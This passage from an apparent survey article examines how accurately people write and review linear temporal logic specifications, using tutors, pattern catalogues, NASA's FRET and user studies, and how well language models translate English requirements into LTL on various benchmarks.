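2. A program puts the formula into English: whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later.
3. Rewriting rules produce the wrong options. Each rule imitates a known misconception, so the tutor can infer from a wrong choice what the learner probably misunderstands.

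For this formula, dropping the G gives e → F h, dropping the F gives G(e → h), and confusing the quantifiers gives F(e → h). Random edits would produce options like G(e ∧ F h), which few learners would choose because nothing in the sentence suggests an "and".

After a wrong choice, the tutor shows a trace on which the two formulas differ and explains how the formulas are related. It also estimates which misconceptions the learner has, giving recent mistakes more weight, and generates more formulas with the operators involved. Once a learner has made five mistakes, the tutor describes the most likely misconception and explains why it is wrong.

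Two of the published rules can't produce a wrong option because each rewrites a formula as an equivalent one. One rewrites φ U ψ as (φ U ψ) ∧ F ψ, and the other rewrites (¬φ) U φ as F φ. An equivalence check can remove these options before learners see them. But the first rule is the tutor's only one for the weak until error, which was common among the surveyed students, so the check would leave no options for that error.

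The program's English translations have problems too. It translates G(φ → X(ψ U χ)) as "whenever φ happens, ψ will hold until χ holds", which omits the X, so the learner has to supply the same shift in time that Gordon found in people's mistakes. If no pattern fits, the program translates operator by operator, producing sentences like "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds". The team calls such wording confusing but avoids using a language model because a wrong translation would teach learners the wrong thing.

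The 2025 paper on the tutor reports its users' mistakes but does not test whether they improved. The talk describes a way to test this by modelling how the chance of a correct answer depends on the student, the difficulty of the formula and the number of questions answered so far. Even a clear improvement would only show that people get better at choosing from the tutor's options, which is easier than writing a formula from scratch.

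Teaching of this kind also depends on people making the same mistakes repeatedly. Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, tested this on several logics. They had a language model propose rules that turn wrong formulas into right ones, then checked by program how many student answers each rule repairs. One rule swaps the two sides of an implication, which repairs students' common mistake of translating "Bob only goes if Celine does" as C → B instead of B → C. People evidently misread English conditionals even when translating into a logic without time.

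| Logic | Pairs of wrong and right formulas | Share that the rules repair |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic (no time) | 6,106 | 84% |
| Modal logic (possibility and necessity) | 12,482 | 79% |
| Computation tree logic (time with branching futures) | 7,210 | 36% |

If mistakes in linear temporal logic are as varied as those in computation tree logic, a tutor that works from a fixed catalogue will miss many of them. But the low share may also mean that the language model failed to find the right rules. Killich and colleagues also caution that a rule can repair a formula without corresponding to a real misunderstanding.

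### Property specification patterns

Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett surveyed 555 specifications from at least 35 sources for *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999) and found that 92% matched a pattern in a small catalogue. The most common pattern was response, in which one event must follow another. To write a specification, a user picks a pattern and a scope, which is the part of the trace where the pattern must hold, and copies the formula from the catalogue. About four in five of the specifications surveyed applied to the whole trace. The survey shows that the catalogue covers most of the specifications people write, but it does not show whether those specifications match what their writers meant.

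For example, suppose a lift must keep its doors shut while it travels between floors. The pattern is absence, because "the doors are open" must never be true within the scope. In the formulas below, "leave" marks the state in which the lift leaves a floor, and "arrive" marks the state in which it reaches one.

| Scope | Formula for "the doors are never open" |
|---|---|
| Globally | G ¬open |
| Before arrive | F arrive → (¬open U arrive) |
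| After leave | G(leave → G ¬open) |
| Between leave and arrive | G((leave ∧ ¬arrive ∧ F arrive) → (¬open U arrive)) |
| After leave until arrive | G((leave ∧ ¬arrive) → (¬open W arrive)) |

"Globally" would trap the passengers, and "after leave" would trap them from the first departure onward. "Between" and "after … until" sound alike, but they differ when the lift gets stuck. "Between" applies only if the lift eventually arrives, so it accepts {leave} {open} {} …, where the lift leaves, opens its doors between floors and never arrives. "After … until" rejects this trace. An engineer needs "after … until" to prevent people from falling down the shaft, but may prefer "between" so that the doors of a stuck lift can open for a rescue.

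The catalogue prevents most of the mistakes found in the surveys. People who copy its formulas can't forget the outer G, misplace a bracket or choose U where W is right. But they still have to choose the pattern and the scope, and the names can mislead them. For example, the pattern for limiting how often something happens counts the number of times it starts, not the number of states it lasts. If someone needs red to be on in at most one state and uses this pattern with a limit of one, the formula still allows red to stay on for many states in a row.

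### One requirement in NASA's FRET

Controlled English hides the formulas altogether. Dimitra Giannakopoulou and colleagues at NASA developed FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which translates sentences with a fixed structure into temporal logic. A sentence names a component and a response, and may add a scope, a condition and a timing. For example, an engineer might enter:

*When overloaded the lift shall immediately satisfy door_open.*

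The condition is "when overloaded" and the timing is "immediately". FRET reads "when" as the moment at which the condition becomes true, and also counts a condition that is true from the start. On infinite traces, the sentence therefore means:

(overloaded → door_open) ∧ G((¬overloaded ∧ X overloaded) → X door_open)

The left half covers a lift that starts out overloaded, and the right half covers each later moment at which an overload begins. Few people would write this formula correctly by hand. But the formula only requires the doors to be open when the overload begins. The trace {overloaded, door_open} {overloaded} … satisfies it, although the doors close while the lift is still overloaded. To keep them open throughout, the engineer has to write "The lift shall always satisfy (overloaded => door_open)", which means G(overloaded → door_open). FRET accepts both sentences and can't check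 which one the engineer needs. If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so the doors could open long after the overload began.

FRET displays a diagram and the formula next to the sentence so that writers can notice such problems. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues consider such support necessary for recovering from errors. They argue that the wording should also prevent errors by meaning what people take it to mean.

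### Do people understand the templates?

People are more accurate with templates than with raw LTL. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun describe two experiments with 216 participants in total, each of whom worked with LTL, property specification patterns or Event Processing Language, a query language for streams of events. Participants understood the patterns best and LTL worst. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic, event processing language*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) had 215 participants write specifications. Those who used patterns were the most accurate overall, but more advanced users did about equally well with the event language. The second study is more relevant here because its participants wrote specifications instead of only reading them.

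People often misunderstand LTL, so templates can be easier to understand than LTL and still be misread. Henkel and colleagues tested how well readers understand the formal meaning of templates in HanforPL, a language that covers requirements such as "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second". The participants, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, compared each of 17 templates with four timing diagrams and said whether the behaviour in each diagram met the requirement. A program determined the right answers. Of the 36 people in the analysis, the 26 without training in HanforPL got 75% right and the 10 with training got 79%. Guessing would give 50%, but the team deliberately included many difficult cases. On the simplest template, "R holds", people got 99% right.

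| Phrase in the template | What the diagram tests | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R is already true at the start, which doesn't count | 11–17% |
| "S holds after at most 1 second" | S holds at the same time as R, which is allowed | 47% |
| "T holds afterwards" | T need not stay true for good | 53–72% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may hold without R | 61–64% |

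Scores of 11–17% on yes-or-no questions are far below chance, so most readers must have shared an interpretation that the language doesn't use. They probably assumed that R had been false just before the diagram began. FRET does count a condition that is true from the start, so an engineer who moves a requirement between the tools could change its meaning even though the intent stays the same.

These results also support the linguistic explanation. Participants never saw a formula, but about half still expected S to come after R when the template also allowed both at once. Gordon found the same shift in time in conditionals. The designers are also partly to blame, because by their own account they gave "holds after at most" two inconsistent meanings. With a triggering condition, S has to hold only for some interval, and 89–92% of answers fitted this meaning. Without a condition, R has to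 stay true from then on, and only 53% of answers fitted that meaning.

Experience with formal logic predicted the scores well (correlation 0.65), while experience with requirements engineering did not, even though the language is meant to spare engineers the logic. In one question, all six participants with little training in logic assumed that "T holds afterwards" meant that T must stay true for good. The team proposes adding words such as "immediately" and "persistently" to the templates, but worries that too many adverbs would again make the sentences hard to read. All 68 questions applied to the whole trace, so the experiment did not test whether readers can tell "between" from "after … until".

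## Can people tell by reading a specification whether it is right?

Teaching and templates don't prevent every wrong formula, so projects usually rely on a second person to review the specification and decide whether it matches the intent. Review only works if people can tell from a formula which behaviors it allows, and many researchers assume they can. Roy and Huang, for example, call temporal logic a "compact and interpretable language", although they add that writing formulas is error-prone, particularly for non-experts.

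Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for the evidence behind such claims. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic specifications as interpretable by humans. Three of the papers cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none reported an experiment in which anyone but the authors tried to interpret the formulas. The researchers then ran such an experiment.

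### A game of capture the flag

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and members of formal methods research groups. They judged specifications for a game on a grid, in which the blue team has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Each item showed a starting map and an STL specification, and blue could follow any plan that satisfied the specification. Participants chose one of three answers:

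- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

An item built to these rules might look like this. Blue starts at home, the flag is six squares away, and the only red player is far from both. The specification is:

G[0,20] (distance to red ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,20] (at flag) ∧ F[0,20] (at home)

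The brackets limit each operator to the next 20 steps. Blue is already at home at step 0, which satisfies the last part of the formula, so blue can walk to the flag and stay there, even though the formula seems to cover everything blue has to do. The third answer is therefore right. Replacing the last two parts with F[0,10] (at flag ∧ F[0,10] (at home)) forces blue to return and makes the specification valid. If the red player stood right next to the flag, no plan could satisfy either version.

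In this experiment, a formula that allowed only one of many winning routes counted as valid, even though it was too strong, so the participants were mainly looking for formulas that accepted too much.

Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text with no logical symbols, and as decision trees. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 items drawn at random from a pool of 60, and earned more for each correct answer. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that they were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

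Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 items right (45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). They preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. This is discouraging for *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), which proposes that language models explain each formula in English so that non-experts can check it. However, those explanations map parts of the requirement to parts of the formula, which the text format did not do.

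### How 45% compares with guessing

Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who always answered "valid" without reading them would get about 50% right, which is more than the average participant did. Picking one of the three answers at random would get 33%, and answering "valid" 80% of the time while dividing the rest equally between the two kinds of "invalid" would get 45%. The average score therefore doesn't show that participants learned anything from the specifications. It may also understate what they noticed, because people who recognized that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

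Participants were right more than half the time on valid specifications, but less than half the time on those that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, meaning a tendency to accept a specification whether or not it is valid. Having three answer options exaggerates the second result, since a random guesser would also get two thirds of those cases wrong. The valid cases are better evidence of a bias, because a guesser would get only a third of them right. The overall average implies that participants got less than about 40% of the invalid cases right.

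This bias leads reviewers to approve faulty specifications. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the example above, a reader who pictures blue fetching the flag and walking home would call the specification valid. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace judgements from the 2022 survey by Greenman and colleagues, and found that the students had more trouble with traces that violate a formula than with traces that satisfy it.

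### Training and confidence

Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods. The team had lowered some self-ratings because a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (rank correlation of 0.28).

The familiar group was also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. A project team therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide whether to trust an approval.

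For the same reason, opinion surveys are weak evidence that a specification is right. In the evaluation of *SpecSyn* (2026), a system that generates program specifications, 17 trained students rated from 1 to 5 how well specifications captured what a program was meant to do. They gave favourable ratings but were not asked to find errors.

### Does working through examples help?

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether people judge specifications better if they first have to construct examples. Siu was part of this team too. They used a simpler game, in which a robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, under one of three conditions:

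- The control group only had to answer.
- The second group had to draw routes before answering. To answer "valid", they needed three winning routes that satisfied the specification, and to answer "invalid", one losing route that satisfied it. Nobody told them whether their routes really did satisfy it.
- The third group had the same task, but software rejected any route that broke the specification. After three failed attempts in a row they could give up on an item, which counted as a wrong answer.

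Educators call this kind of exercise active learning. The table leaves out eight people who, by the team's criteria, had given up on the experiment.

| Condition | People | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No active learning | 13 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Active learning, no feedback | 15 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Active learning with feedback | 15 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

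The overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between the third group and the control group runs from −6 to +16 points. Any benefit would also have to be large enough to justify taking twice as long.

It is tempting to read the rise from 45% to 65% as progress, but the two experiments differ too much for that.

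| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer options | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy of random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Symbols per specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |

Participants beat random guessing by 12 percentage points in the first experiment and by 15 in the second. The second used longer formulas, which should make it harder, but it also had a simpler game and excluded people who gave up. Active learning can't explain the higher figure, because the control group scored 62% without it.

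The bias towards "valid" did not clearly reappear, since accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the specification was valid. One possible reason is that accepting a specification took more work for two of the three groups, who had to draw three routes to accept it and only one to reject it.

### Understanding the formula or predicting the game

To answer correctly, a participant has to understand the formula and then look for a losing route among those it allows. People can fail at either step, and the routes they drew help show which one.

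In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. Some were one step over a time limit, and others left whole parts of the formula unsatisfied. A few participants may not have tried, but many of these errors suggest that people misread the formula or applied it wrongly. With feedback, the software rejected 108 of 506 routes, or 21%.

Other participants seem to have understood the formula but failed to find a route that it permits and that loses. In the group without feedback, people who wrongly accepted an invalid specification were more likely than those who rightly rejected it to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They had found only permitted routes that win. Some of those who rejected it based their correct answer on a route that the specification forbids.

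The pattern was reversed for valid specifications, but this follows from the design. No losing route satisfies a valid specification, so anyone who rejects a valid specification because of a losing route must have drawn a route that violates it. Feedback can expose this error, but it can't stop people from accepting an invalid specification, because three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. One participant dealt with this by imagining a "suicidal" robot trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

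The experiments therefore measure a harder skill than the 2022 survey, in which people described formulas in English. But reviewers need that skill, because a formula that is too weak looks fine until somebody thinks of the bad behaviour it allows.

Siu and colleagues explicitly make no claim about how well people would validate real robots. Their participants were new to the task, did not know how often specifications are valid, and lost only a small bonus if they approved a bad one. Hurley and colleagues add that real intentions are vaguer than "win the game" and that a single session may be too short for active learning to work.

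### Engineers reading a model checker's output

Professional engineers also have trouble with specifications. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results*, surveyed 41 engineers at Bosch who had at least some knowledge of formal methods. They found that 44% of the engineers considered formal notation at least slightly hard to understand, and 73% considered it at least slightly hard to identify inconsistent specifications. A safety engineer with expert knowledge said of notations such as LTL that "often you just think you understood correctly what they mean".

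In one experiment, 13 engineers looked for inconsistencies between the requirements for a whole system and those for its components. They first saw a model checker's raw output for an airbag system, a violated formula and a counterexample. The researchers had highlighted the inconsistent specifications in the formula. Even so, only four engineers identified all the inconsistent specifications. One identified some, four chose entirely wrong ones, and four gave no opinion. Yet nine of the 13 agreed at least somewhat that the output let them understand the inconsistencies.

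Within 15 days, the same engineers worked on a more complex power steering system. This time a tool restated the conflicting requirements in structured English, named the components involved and marked the faulty state in the counterexample. Nine engineers identified all the inconsistent specifications, and the other four identified some.

The explanation listed those specifications, so the improvement partly reflects engineers' ability to find the answer in the text. More engineers also explained the cause correctly (11, up from four) and proposed a correct fix (nine, up from four), which is more informative. But the experiment had no control group, the engineers had already practised on the airbag system, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

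Checking specifications against each other is also different from checking them against what somebody wants. One engineer in the survey pointed out that making a flawed specification consistent brings no benefit.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot looked for mistakes that many trained readers share. They tested 120 people who knew Z, a notation for specifying programs with set theory and logic. Z lacks LTL's temporal operators, but both use "and", "or", "not" and "if".

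In one task, the specification for a nuclear reactor stated that if the cooler temperature is above the maximum, the reactor status is not "OK". Participants learned that the status was not "OK" and had to say what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the status could have another cause, but it is tempting to conclude that the temperature was too high.

In the experiment on "if", participants got 98% right when they could apply the rule directly, inferring a bad status from a high temperature. They averaged between 73% and 85% on the three other kinds of inference, and in some versions up to 45% drew an invalid conclusion. More experienced users did better. Participants also did better with realistic names (90% correct) than with abstract rules about colours and shapes (79%), though in the other experiments the abstract versions were often easier.

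Many participants gave the same wrong answers. In an earlier pilot study, every participant made the same error when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that peer reviewers may well overlook such errors.

They also found that the way a rule is written affects how well people reason with it. Their example is a missile system that reports either a hit or a miss:

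- If the position differs from the target, the report is "miss".
- If the report is "hit", the position equals the target.

The two rules are logically equivalent, but a reader who knows the report is "hit" can apply the second directly but has to reason backwards from the first. A statistical model the team fitted to its data predicts that an expert will fail to draw the right conclusion 4.4% of the time from the first rule and 0.5% from the second. For a novice, the model's coefficients give about 21% and 3%. The model is tentative and accounts for only 18% of the variation in the answers, but it suggests that a formula can pass an equivalence test against the reference and still be much harder to review. Loomes and Vinter (1996), in *Formal methods*, recommend choosing equivalent forms that people find easier to reason about.

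### A review that found errors

Reading does catch errors under better conditions. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a human review of 300 reference problems for program specifications, which are not temporal. Reviewers compared each of four components with a written problem description, using a set question for each component. Together, the review and separate attempts to prove theorems about the specifications exposed specification errors in 14 problems. The reviewers caught 12 of these, including nine where a proof had already succeeded but had proved the wrong statement. They missed the other two, which the proof attempts exposed. The count excludes any errors that both methods missed.

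## How accurately do language models translate English into LTL?

The earliest programs for translating English into temporal logic used hand-written grammars and accepted only restricted English. Researchers then trained neural networks on pairs of sentences and formulas. DeepSTL (2022) learned to translate English requirements into signal temporal logic this way. Lang2LTL and NL2TL (both 2023) added large language models. Lang2LTL translated navigation commands for robots. In NL2TL, GPT-3.5 replaced each basic statement with a placeholder, so that "You have an apple until you eat it" became "prop1 until prop2", and a small trained network called T5 turned the result into prop1 U prop2. Most researchers now build on general-purpose models, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) reports that these outperform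 the earlier neural translators on shared benchmarks.

Published accuracy figures range from under 10% to 100%. GPT-4o scored 8.3% on the benchmark in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), mainly because it picked the wrong atomic propositions, while T5 scored 100% on VLTL-Bench in July 2025. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 73% and 97% in November 2026, depending on the benchmark. Much of this range comes from differences between the tests, so a score means little unless the reader knows what the model had to do and how the researchers graded its output.

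### A benchmark of random formulas

Most benchmarks contain a few dozen formulas with the propositions swapped around. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, wanted to know whether high scores survive on more varied and complicated formulas. They built their benchmark backwards, from formulas to sentences:

1. Spot, the LTL toolkit, generates random formulas of a chosen size with up to ten propositions.
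2. A program discards formulas that are unsatisfiable, trivial or equivalent to one already in the set. This left 897 formulas.
3. The program rewrites each formula without implications and with every "not" directly in front of a proposition, so r → F b becomes ¬r ∨ F b. Where this changed the text, the team kept both versions, which brought the total to 1,475.
4. Fixed rules turn each formula into English, operator by operator, with phrases such as "always … holds" and "… holds until … holds".
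5. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat each paraphrase the sentence. With the rule-based sentence, that makes four wordings per formula and 5,900 pairs in all.

The sentences contain placeholders such as prop_1, so the models only had to get the logic right. An answer counted as correct if Spot verified that it was equivalent to the reference formula. The zero-shot prompt contained only instructions, and the few-shot prompt also included six worked examples.

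| Model (tested 2026) | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

The examples helped by four points at most, and the complexity of the formula mattered much more. Bayat and colleagues measured a formula's size by counting its operators and propositions, and its nesting by counting how many temporal operators sit inside one another. G(r → F b) has size 5 and nesting 2. The "exactly one state" formula that so many people in the surveys got wrong, (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r), has size 9 and nesting 3. The benchmark goes up to size 80 and nesting 9. The team also translated each formula into a Büchi automaton, minimized it, and counted its states and transitions, which measures the complexity of the property itself regardless of how it is written.

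The measures are related, since large formulas tend to have large automata. For each model, the team therefore fitted a regression that estimates the effect of each measure while holding the others fixed. The table gives the pooled coefficients as odds.

| One standard deviation more of | Multiplies the odds of a correct answer by | Significant for |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton size | 0.44 | 4 of 5 models |
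| Size of the smallest equivalent formula in the benchmark | 0.65 | 5 of 5 |
| Nesting | 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Length of the English sentence | 0.91 | 1 of 5 |
| Size of the formula as written | 0.92 | 0 of 5 |

For example, a model with about a 67% chance of succeeding on one formula would have about a 47% chance on a formula whose automaton is one standard deviation larger. Long sentences were only slightly harder than short ones when the other measures were held fixed. The models seem to struggle mostly with complicated properties, and much less with wordy descriptions of simple ones.

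It is unclear how far this applies to requirements that people actually write. Most of those fit the pattern catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues, but a random formula with nine nested operators does not, so in that respect the benchmark is harder than ordinary work. But it does not require the model to find the propositions or guess what the author left unsaid, both of which are difficult.

### Why VLTL-Bench scores fell from 100% to about 70%

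In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) introduced VLTL-Bench. They started from 43 templates, each pairing a sentence with a formula, and filled them with actions from three settings: a warehouse, traffic lights, and search and rescue. This produced over 7,000 sentences per setting. Thirty-six of the templates came from expert-written sentences that Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) had collected in *nl2spec* as hard cases for neural translators.

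Bayat and colleagues summarize the published accuracy on VLTL-Bench as 95–100%, then report only 62–76% for their own, much newer models. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the higher one belongs to the T5 network from NL2TL, which English and colleagues trained for the task. That network scored 100% on all three VLTL-Bench settings, and the 95% comes from an older data set in the same table. GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model prompted with the nl2spec method, scored 88–92% on the three settings.

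T5 probably got its perfect score more through memory than understanding. Placeholders had already replaced the actions in its input, which reduced the thousands of sentences to little more than the 43 templates. A network that has seen each template many times in training only has to recognize it. Schön and colleagues removed this advantage by splitting a different data set so that no test formula had the same arrangement of operators as a training formula. The best of the five language models they fine-tuned got 52%. Their own translator, which builds the formula by answering multiple-choice questions, got 66% after training on extra generated sentences and 44% without them. Of the errors from one training run without the extra sentences, 96% had the wrong arrangement of operators.

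The retest was also very small. Bayat and colleagues evidently used one sentence per formula, since every score they report for VLTL-Bench is a multiple of 1/42 and they count 42 distinct formulas among the 43 templates.

| Model (tested 2026) | Zero-shot, of 42 | Few-shot, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29 | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 | 31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28 | 29 |
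| Mistral Medium | 26 | 28 |

The best result, 32 of 42, has a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 87%. The models' scores differ by a few sentences, which is too little to rank them.

Some of the answers that counted as wrong may have been reasonable. One VLTL-Bench template begins "If prop_1 holds and prop_2 holds next" and requires prop_3 one step later. Its reference formula starts with G ("globally"), which nothing in the sentence corresponds to. The G gives the sentence the habitual reading that Gordon found behind many missing-always errors. In the retest, the models were instructed to preserve the exact meaning, and one of the six worked examples translated "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as prop_1 → G prop_2, with no G in front. A model that followed this example would be marked wrong on the VLTL-Bench sentence. The nl2spec collection has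 a similar "If b holds then …" sentence whose reference also lacks the outer G, so the "if" references in VLTL-Bench may be inconsistent. T5 could learn from its training data which templates need the outer G, but a prompted model has to guess.

None of this fully explains why GPT-4.1-mini did better in 2025 than GPT-5.5 did in 2026. The prompts differed, and VLTL-Bench draws templates with few propositions more often than the retest did, which may have made the original test easier. Neither paper reports results by template, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

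### The newest models

In November 2026, Schön and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of robot commands, as baselines for the small translators they were developing. The hardest set comes from Bayat and colleagues, who had turned their abstract sentences into instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions. Another contains instructions to visit numbered places, carry objects and take photos. The third, which is new, contains commands for a mine rover, each combining up to three requirements from eleven families.

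| Translator (November 2026) | Coloured regions (1,992 pairs) | Places and objects (678) | Mine rover (599) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 73.3% | 88.5% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' trained translator | 66.3% | 80.0% | 95.4% |
| Best fine-tuned small language model | 52.2% | 80.1% | 83.6% |
| Best small language model without fine-tuning | 38.0% | 57.5% | 33.7% |

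Claude Opus 4.7 had scored only 48% on the coloured regions in the test by Bayat and colleagues. The newer model surely accounts for some of the 26-point rise, but the two teams used different prompts and probably selected different sentences. Schön and colleagues also ran each of the two large models only once, and GPT-6 Astra might do better with more reasoning.

The remaining quarter of the answers on the coloured regions may not all be the models' mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote these instructions to make them sound natural, but some are still odd. In one example from its prompt, a robot that is in the green region "must always stay in the yellow region." The formula, green → G yellow, constrains the robot only if it starts in the green region, and if the two regions don't overlap, the formula forbids starting there. Hardly anybody would give that order, so a translator that tries to infer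 a sensible intention is likely to infer a different one. Bayat and colleagues describe a human check of the abstract sentences but not of these rewritten ones.

The mine rover results show how much wording affects accuracy, even when the formulas are simple. The best fine-tuned small model scored about 95% on new formulas when the commands were phrased like the training data, and 84% when a language model had paraphrased them. The large models were not fine-tuned, but their prompts contained rules and examples, which may have clarified some points left open in the commands.

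### What counts as a correct answer

A grader can compare two formulas by their text, by the sets of traces that satisfy them, or by whether they agree on a few traces. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses exact text matching on three academic benchmarks, where two earlier tools score around 90%. Scores can be this high under exact matching because the formulas in these benchmarks are short and regular, so there is usually one obvious way to write them. With less regular formulas, text matching would reject many correct answers. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (August 2026), GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of six models on the first attempt but the least consistent, because it often wrote the same property in different ways.

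Equivalence checking avoids this problem, but it does not always check whether the propositions are right. *GinSign* (2025) therefore distinguishes plain equivalence from grounded equivalence. Under plain equivalence, prop1 → F prop2 is correct whatever the placeholders refer to, while grounded equivalence also requires each proposition to name the right condition in the system.

VLTL-Bench shows how much harder translation is when the system must also match the words in a sentence to known objects. In its warehouse sentences, for example, "long chair" means the object "bench", and "glass for alcoholic beverage" means "wine_glass". In July 2025, the best of three GPT models matched every proposition in a sentence 69% of the time for search and rescue, 51% for traffic lights and 13% for the warehouse. Complete systems built from the best component for each step scored only 26–60%, even though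 T5 had a perfect score on the logic.

Those end-to-end figures are probably too high. NL2TL's score for the warehouse is 46%, which seems impossible if the best available method identifies all the propositions in only 13% of the sentences. Eight of the nine end-to-end figures are also identical to figures elsewhere in the paper for a weaker test, and the ninth differs by less than a point. A formula passes the weaker test if it accepts one good example trace and rejects one bad one. Many wrong formulas can do that, as the "exactly one state" formulas showed, so an equivalence test would presumably give lower scores.

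Some low scores arise because the model writes invalid LTL. In *LTLGuard* (2026), only 10% of the formulas from Mistral-7B, a small open model, were valid, and 7% were correct. When software enforced the grammar and supplied relevant examples, 93% were valid but only 39% were correct.

### Real requirements and repeated attempts

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* is one of the few papers that test models on text people wrote for another purpose. In it, Newcomb and Ochoa took 15 requirements from seven software requirements documents and had six models translate each one five times in separate sessions, letting each model define its own propositions. The researchers then judged all 450 formulas by hand.

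On average, a single attempt was correct 63% of the time for GPT-5-mini and 83% for GPT-5.2, with the other four models in between. When each model had five attempts and only one had to be correct, the range rose to 87–93%. The five-attempt figures are only useful to someone who can pick out the correct formula, and the review experiments suggest that many people can't. For this reason, Newcomb and Ochoa consider the single-attempt figure more relevant to industry.

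Human graders can allow for ambiguity and different choices of propositions, but they can also make the same errors that the surveys found. In one answer that the paper prints, GPT-5.2 translated the easiest requirement as (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. This formula has no G, so it constrains only the first two states, but a requirement in a software document normally applies at all times. The graders marked all 30 answers to this requirement as correct. If the requirement was meant to hold at all times, they missed the most common mistake in the surveys, and the true accuracy is lower than reported.

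Longer texts are harder still. *NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compared robot instructions of about nine words with sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each translated every text into LTL on finite traces at two randomness settings, producing four formulas per text. All four had the same meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the driving code sections. Formulas with different meanings can't all match the intended property, so at least one was wrong for the other 75% of the sections.

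No reference formulas exist for these laws, so human raters checked the output of Saha and colleagues' own system, which has the models revise their formulas in response to traces on which they disagree. For each of the 106 usable results, the raters looked at one short trace that violated the formula and decided whether it also broke the law. They agreed that it did in 89 cases (84%). In the other 17, the formula apparently forbids something legal, or at least something the raters weren't sure was illegal. The 89 could still contain errors, because the raters saw only one trace for each formula and none that it accepts, so a formula that permits too much could easily pass.

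### Errors in the benchmarks

A benchmark marks correct translations wrong if its sentence and reference formula don't match. To find such mismatches, Bayat and colleagues had a person review the paraphrases that every model had failed to translate and rewrite them where necessary. This affected 29.3% of all paraphrases, or about 1,300, and raised the models' average score by 9.3 points zero-shot and 10.7 few-shot. The table above shows the corrected scores, which average 57% zero-shot and 59% few-shot. Without the correction, both averages would have been around 48%.

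The correction could only raise the scores, because every model had failed on the sentences that the team changed. The size of the increase implies that the models then translated somewhat under half of the rewritten sentences correctly. The rest were presumably hard for reasons that better wording didn't remove. The team didn't review paraphrases that at least one model had translated as intended, so some of those may still be ambiguous.

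Older benchmarks have errors in the formulas too. English and colleagues print an example from each of several data sets, and two of these references don't do what their sentences require:

- In Cleanup World, one instruction sends a robot to the blue room and then onward, with the words "stop when you reach the green room". The reference is F(blue ∧ F green). A robot that passes through the green room without stopping satisfies it, so the formula is too weak.
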